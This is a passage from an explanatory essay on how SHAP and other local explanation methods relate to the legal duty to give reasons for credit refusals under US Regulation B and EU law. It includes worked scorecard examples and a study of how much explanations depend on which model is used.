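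The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on the switching function, but when *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations back into predictors, SHAP reproduced the model best and LIME worst, partly because LIME's penalty makes its coefficients too small. A method can account well for the size of an output and still assign importance to features that the model did not use.

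### When a SHAP value can be taken at face value

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a model unless the user knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases. For example, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees.

Even stable Shapley values can be misleading. When the switch is negative, the Shapley value of x3 is always x3/4. A plot of these values against x3 would show a straight rising line, although changing x3 has no effect on the output in any of these cases.

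*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of heart disease. Among patients similar to one person, the SHAP values for age rose with age. But when the researchers increased only that person's age, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of the other features can also change with age, which a plot for age alone does not show.

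They propose that developers supply a card with each explanation. For a given patient, the card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. It also shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the developer varies one feature for each of these patients and keeps the others fixed. If these two changes are close together, a doctor can use the plot to estimate how the prediction would change. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against using the plot this way.

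## The refused loan applicant: when the law asks about one decision

A US lender that refuses someone credit has to give reasons. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A ranking of the features in the lender's model over all applicants cannot meet the duty, because each refused applicant is entitled to the reasons for their own refusal.

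Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The lender must either state its reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The statement must be specific and give the "principal reason(s)". Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough.

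The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender scored or considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence."

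The reasons must also explain the refusal itself. Another US law requires lenders to disclose up to four, or sometimes five, key factors that lowered a credit score they used. Disclosing these doesn't satisfy the ECOA, because the lender may have refused the loan for other reasons. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

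### Points below the average

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor and add them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. Both calculate

shortfall on a factor = average points of a comparison group − applicant's points

and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The comparison group can be all applicants, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

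An invented scorecard has three factors and a passing score of 80. One factor is card use, the share of an applicant's credit card limit that has been used. Lower use earns more points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average near the passing score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Account age | 10 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
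| Card use | 20 | 25 | 5 | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost the most points on account age, then on income, and very few on card use.

The global ranking can be the exact opposite. Suppose the points for card use have a standard deviation of 15 across applicants, those for income 12 and those for account age 10, and the three are independent. Card use then accounts for 48 percent of the variance in total scores, income for 31 percent and account age for 21 percent. A lender that took its reasons from this ranking would tell every refused applicant that card use was the main reason, even someone who got 50 points for card use, 15 for income and 10 for account age. That applicant failed with a total of 75, although their points for card use were 25 above average.

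The commentary's method is a local measure that predates SHAP. A scorecard's total is a plain sum, so each factor's shortfall from the average for all applicants is exactly its Shapley value with the sign reversed. Raising account age to the average would add 20 points whatever the applicant's income or card use, so the order in which we consider the factors makes no difference. The shortfalls add up to the 40 points between this applicant and the average.

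The comparison group does make a difference. Against applicants near the passing score, income has the largest shortfall, at 10, followed by account age at 8, because many people who barely pass also have fairly new accounts. The shortfalls against this group add up to 20, the number of points the applicant needed to pass, so they come closer to answering "why was I refused?" The shortfalls against all applicants explain why the score was below average, but many people with below-average scores get loans.

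Regulation B accepts either group, and the notice need not say which one the lender used. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore put different reasons first for the same person. If the scorecard has three factors, both lenders could list all of them, but if it has 30 and the notice has room for four, the choice of group can determine whether a factor appears. Researchers are still studying this choice for newer models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) cites a work whose title includes the phrase "Comparable passing applicants and the effect of the reference distribution".

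### When the factors interact

A boosted tree model has no separate points for account age that a lender could compare with an average. Suppose such a model gives a typical applicant 100 points. A low income costs 15 points. A new account costs 5 by itself and high card use costs 10 by itself, but the two together cost 40, perhaps because people who quickly use up new credit often default. An applicant with all three problems gets 100 − 15 − 40 = 45 points. There are at least three ways to say how much each factor cost:

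| Factor | Loss if only this factor differs from the typical applicant | Gain if only this factor becomes typical | Shapley value (as a loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Account age | 5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Card use | 10 | 35 | 22.5 |
| Sum | 30 | 80 | 55 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal if we start from the typical applicant, but the least important reason if we start from the refused applicant. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual gap of 55 points.

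*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends values of this kind for models that predict the probability of default. It uses Baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown features from a single reference case, as the last column does with the typical applicant. Baseline Shapley is a natural successor to the scorecard method because it gives the same answer when the factors don't interact. But the commentary allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. Both of those methods rely on an average score for each factor, which a model with interactions doesn't have.

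### What the regulator has changed

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned them not to pick a reason from its sample form if the real reason was not listed there. It withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, as part of a withdrawal of 67 guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

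The circulars explained the existing duty, so withdrawing them did not remove it. Regulation B makes no exception for complex models, and the commentary still requires the actual reasons.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself. A rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a policy that treats everyone alike could still be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, 2026, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law. A second rule, described in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, dropped the reasons for refusals from the data on small-business loans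 that lenders must collect and report to the regulator, which does not change what applicants learn.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) confirms that the April rule did not change the notices, their official interpretation, or the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It also explains why accurate reasons matter for that ban. A lender that could give any plausible reason could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and blame something innocuous.

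Some states are adding further duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct any mistakes in it. A complete list of the data would help someone whose file contains a wrong account date, but it would not show which entries affected the decision.

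### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law addresses the same problem through the right to contest an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed a very good credit standing, and its only explanation was that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight.

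A court in Vienna had to decide what else the company must tell her. The court's expert recommended disclosing the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union told the Vienna court that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company must give one even if the calculation is complex. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. If the profile behind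 the refusal differed from the result CK received, the company must also explain how it arrived at that profile.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was incompatible with EU law.

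The Court also suggested, without requiring it, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a different kind of explanation from the one in Regulation B. A US notice can consist of the words "account age", without saying whether the accounts were too new or by how much. That would probably not be enough in Europe, since the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how.

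### A reason and a change that would help

The factor with the largest shortfall on a scorecard may not be the best one to change. The applicant has 60 points and needs 80. Accounts of average age would add the missing 20, but the applicant would have to wait for them to age. Card use had the smallest shortfall, but improving it may be the quickest way to pass. If the scorecard allows up to 50 points for card use, paying off enough debt to raise that score from 20 to 40 would also bring the total to 80.

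A shortfall measures the distance to an average, and an applicant can score far more than the average of 25 on card use. So even an exact local contribution can correctly identify account age as the reason this applicant scored less than others without identifying the right next step, which may be to pay off the cards.

When features interact, the size of a contribution can also mislead. For the applicant with 45 points, typical card use would add 35 points and bring the score to exactly 80, even though the Shapley value for card use is only 22.5. The gain is larger because the change would also remove the penalty for combining the applicant's card use with a new account. Shapley values can also overstate the effect of a single change. When two problems are redundant, like the two smoke detectors, each has a sizable Shapley value, but fixing only one achieves nothing.

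A lender can find such changes by running the model again with different values, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But many different changes may be enough, so the lender must choose which to report, and some are impossible, such as becoming younger. Changing one value while holding the rest fixed can also be unrealistic. Someone who pays off a card from savings, for example, reduces their savings balance too, which may lower their score. Finally, the result holds only for the current model and passing score, both of which the lender may have replaced by the time the applicant returns.

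Knowing the reason for a refusal is sometimes more useful than knowing what change would lead to approval. An applicant who has had the same account for twelve years and is refused because of "account age" has grounds to suspect an error in the file. Advice to pay off a card would not reveal that error, even if following it would lead to approval.

### Models that agree on the decision and differ on the reasons

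All of this takes the lender's model as given, but a lender usually has several accurate models to choose from. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested whether the choice affects the reasons. The study used 24 datasets, including three on credit and banking, and trained five types of model on each: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosted tree library), a random forest and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like a scorecard. Their average accuracies ranged from 79 to 83 percent.

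The comparison covered only the cases for which all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68 percent of the total. For each of these, the study ranked the features by their SHAP values in every model and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of models. This gave 93,510 comparisons.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.5 | 35.4% |
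| Comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.3 | 18.0% |
| Average correlation between two tree models | 0.676 |
| Average correlation between a tree model and logistic regression | 0.415 |
| Pairs that differed in at least one of the top three features | 76.8% |
| Pairs with no top-three feature in common | 8.0% |

For 200 people in an income dataset who got the same prediction from XGBoost and logistic regression, XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. This difference would matter to a regulator, because an auditor checking whether sex was among the main reasons would find it only in the logistic regression model.

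Some of the disagreement is less surprising than it sounds. Two models give the same yes-or-no answer when one puts the probability at 51 percent and the other at 99 percent, but such different predictions need not have the same explanation. Rank correlation also counts features that hardly matter, whose order is largely arbitrary. Correlations were low in 61 percent of comparisons on the dataset with the most features (856), and in 12 percent on the dataset with only four. The figures for the top three features avoid this problem, but they count a pair as different even if the models only swap the third and fourth features.

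The study attributes the gap between trees and logistic regression to interactions, which trees can represent and logistic regression cannot. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the SHAP values were computed with Tree SHAP for the trees and a sampling method for logistic regression, and the two may treat unknown features differently. The gap was 0.26 with SHAP but 0.08 with LIME, which used the same procedure for both models.

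In a further test on identical training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana regards this as the central result. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical. Neural networks, whose training does depend on the seed, often disagreed with each other, with a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4 percent of their comparisons.

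These objections cast more doubt on the size and cause of the disagreement than on its existence. Even two tree models explained by the same method had an average correlation well below 1.

### What a stated reason can claim

Regulation B requires a lender to give the reasons for the decision it made, and the lender made that decision with one particular model. If that model took off the most points for account age, then "account age" is a correct reason, even if an equally accurate model would have taken off the most points for income.

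We can learn much less about the applicant from the reason. If an equally accurate model would have produced a different reason, then "Your accounts are too new" is partly a result of the lender's choice of model, even though it sounds like a finding about the applicant's reliability that any competent lender would agree with. The reason also doesn't show that new accounts cause defaults.

Thackshanaramana proposes checking how much a reason depends on the model. For each case, the lender averages the rank correlations between all pairs of accurate models it has trained. When the average was above 0.7, a model left out of the average agreed with the explanation 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests sending cases below 0.5 to a human reviewer instead of reporting any one model's explanation.

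The cutoffs come from the same datasets as these success rates, so they may work less well elsewhere. A US lender must give reasons for every refusal, so it can't withhold them because other models disagree. It could use the check when choosing a model, or have an employee review such applications before deciding. If the employee then made the decision, the reasons would have to come from that review.

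Being able to choose among models, comparison groups and ways to divide interactions also lets a lender look for the most presentable reason. Fixing these choices before any applications arrive would stop the lender from doing this case by case. The lender could then easily write a more informative notice for the scorecard: "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 20 points on account age, 15 on income and 5 on card use, and you were 20 points short of approval." For the applicant whose problems interact, the lender could say just as definitely how a change would have affected the decision: "With typical card use and everything else the same, your score would have been 80 instead of 45, and we would have approved the loan."
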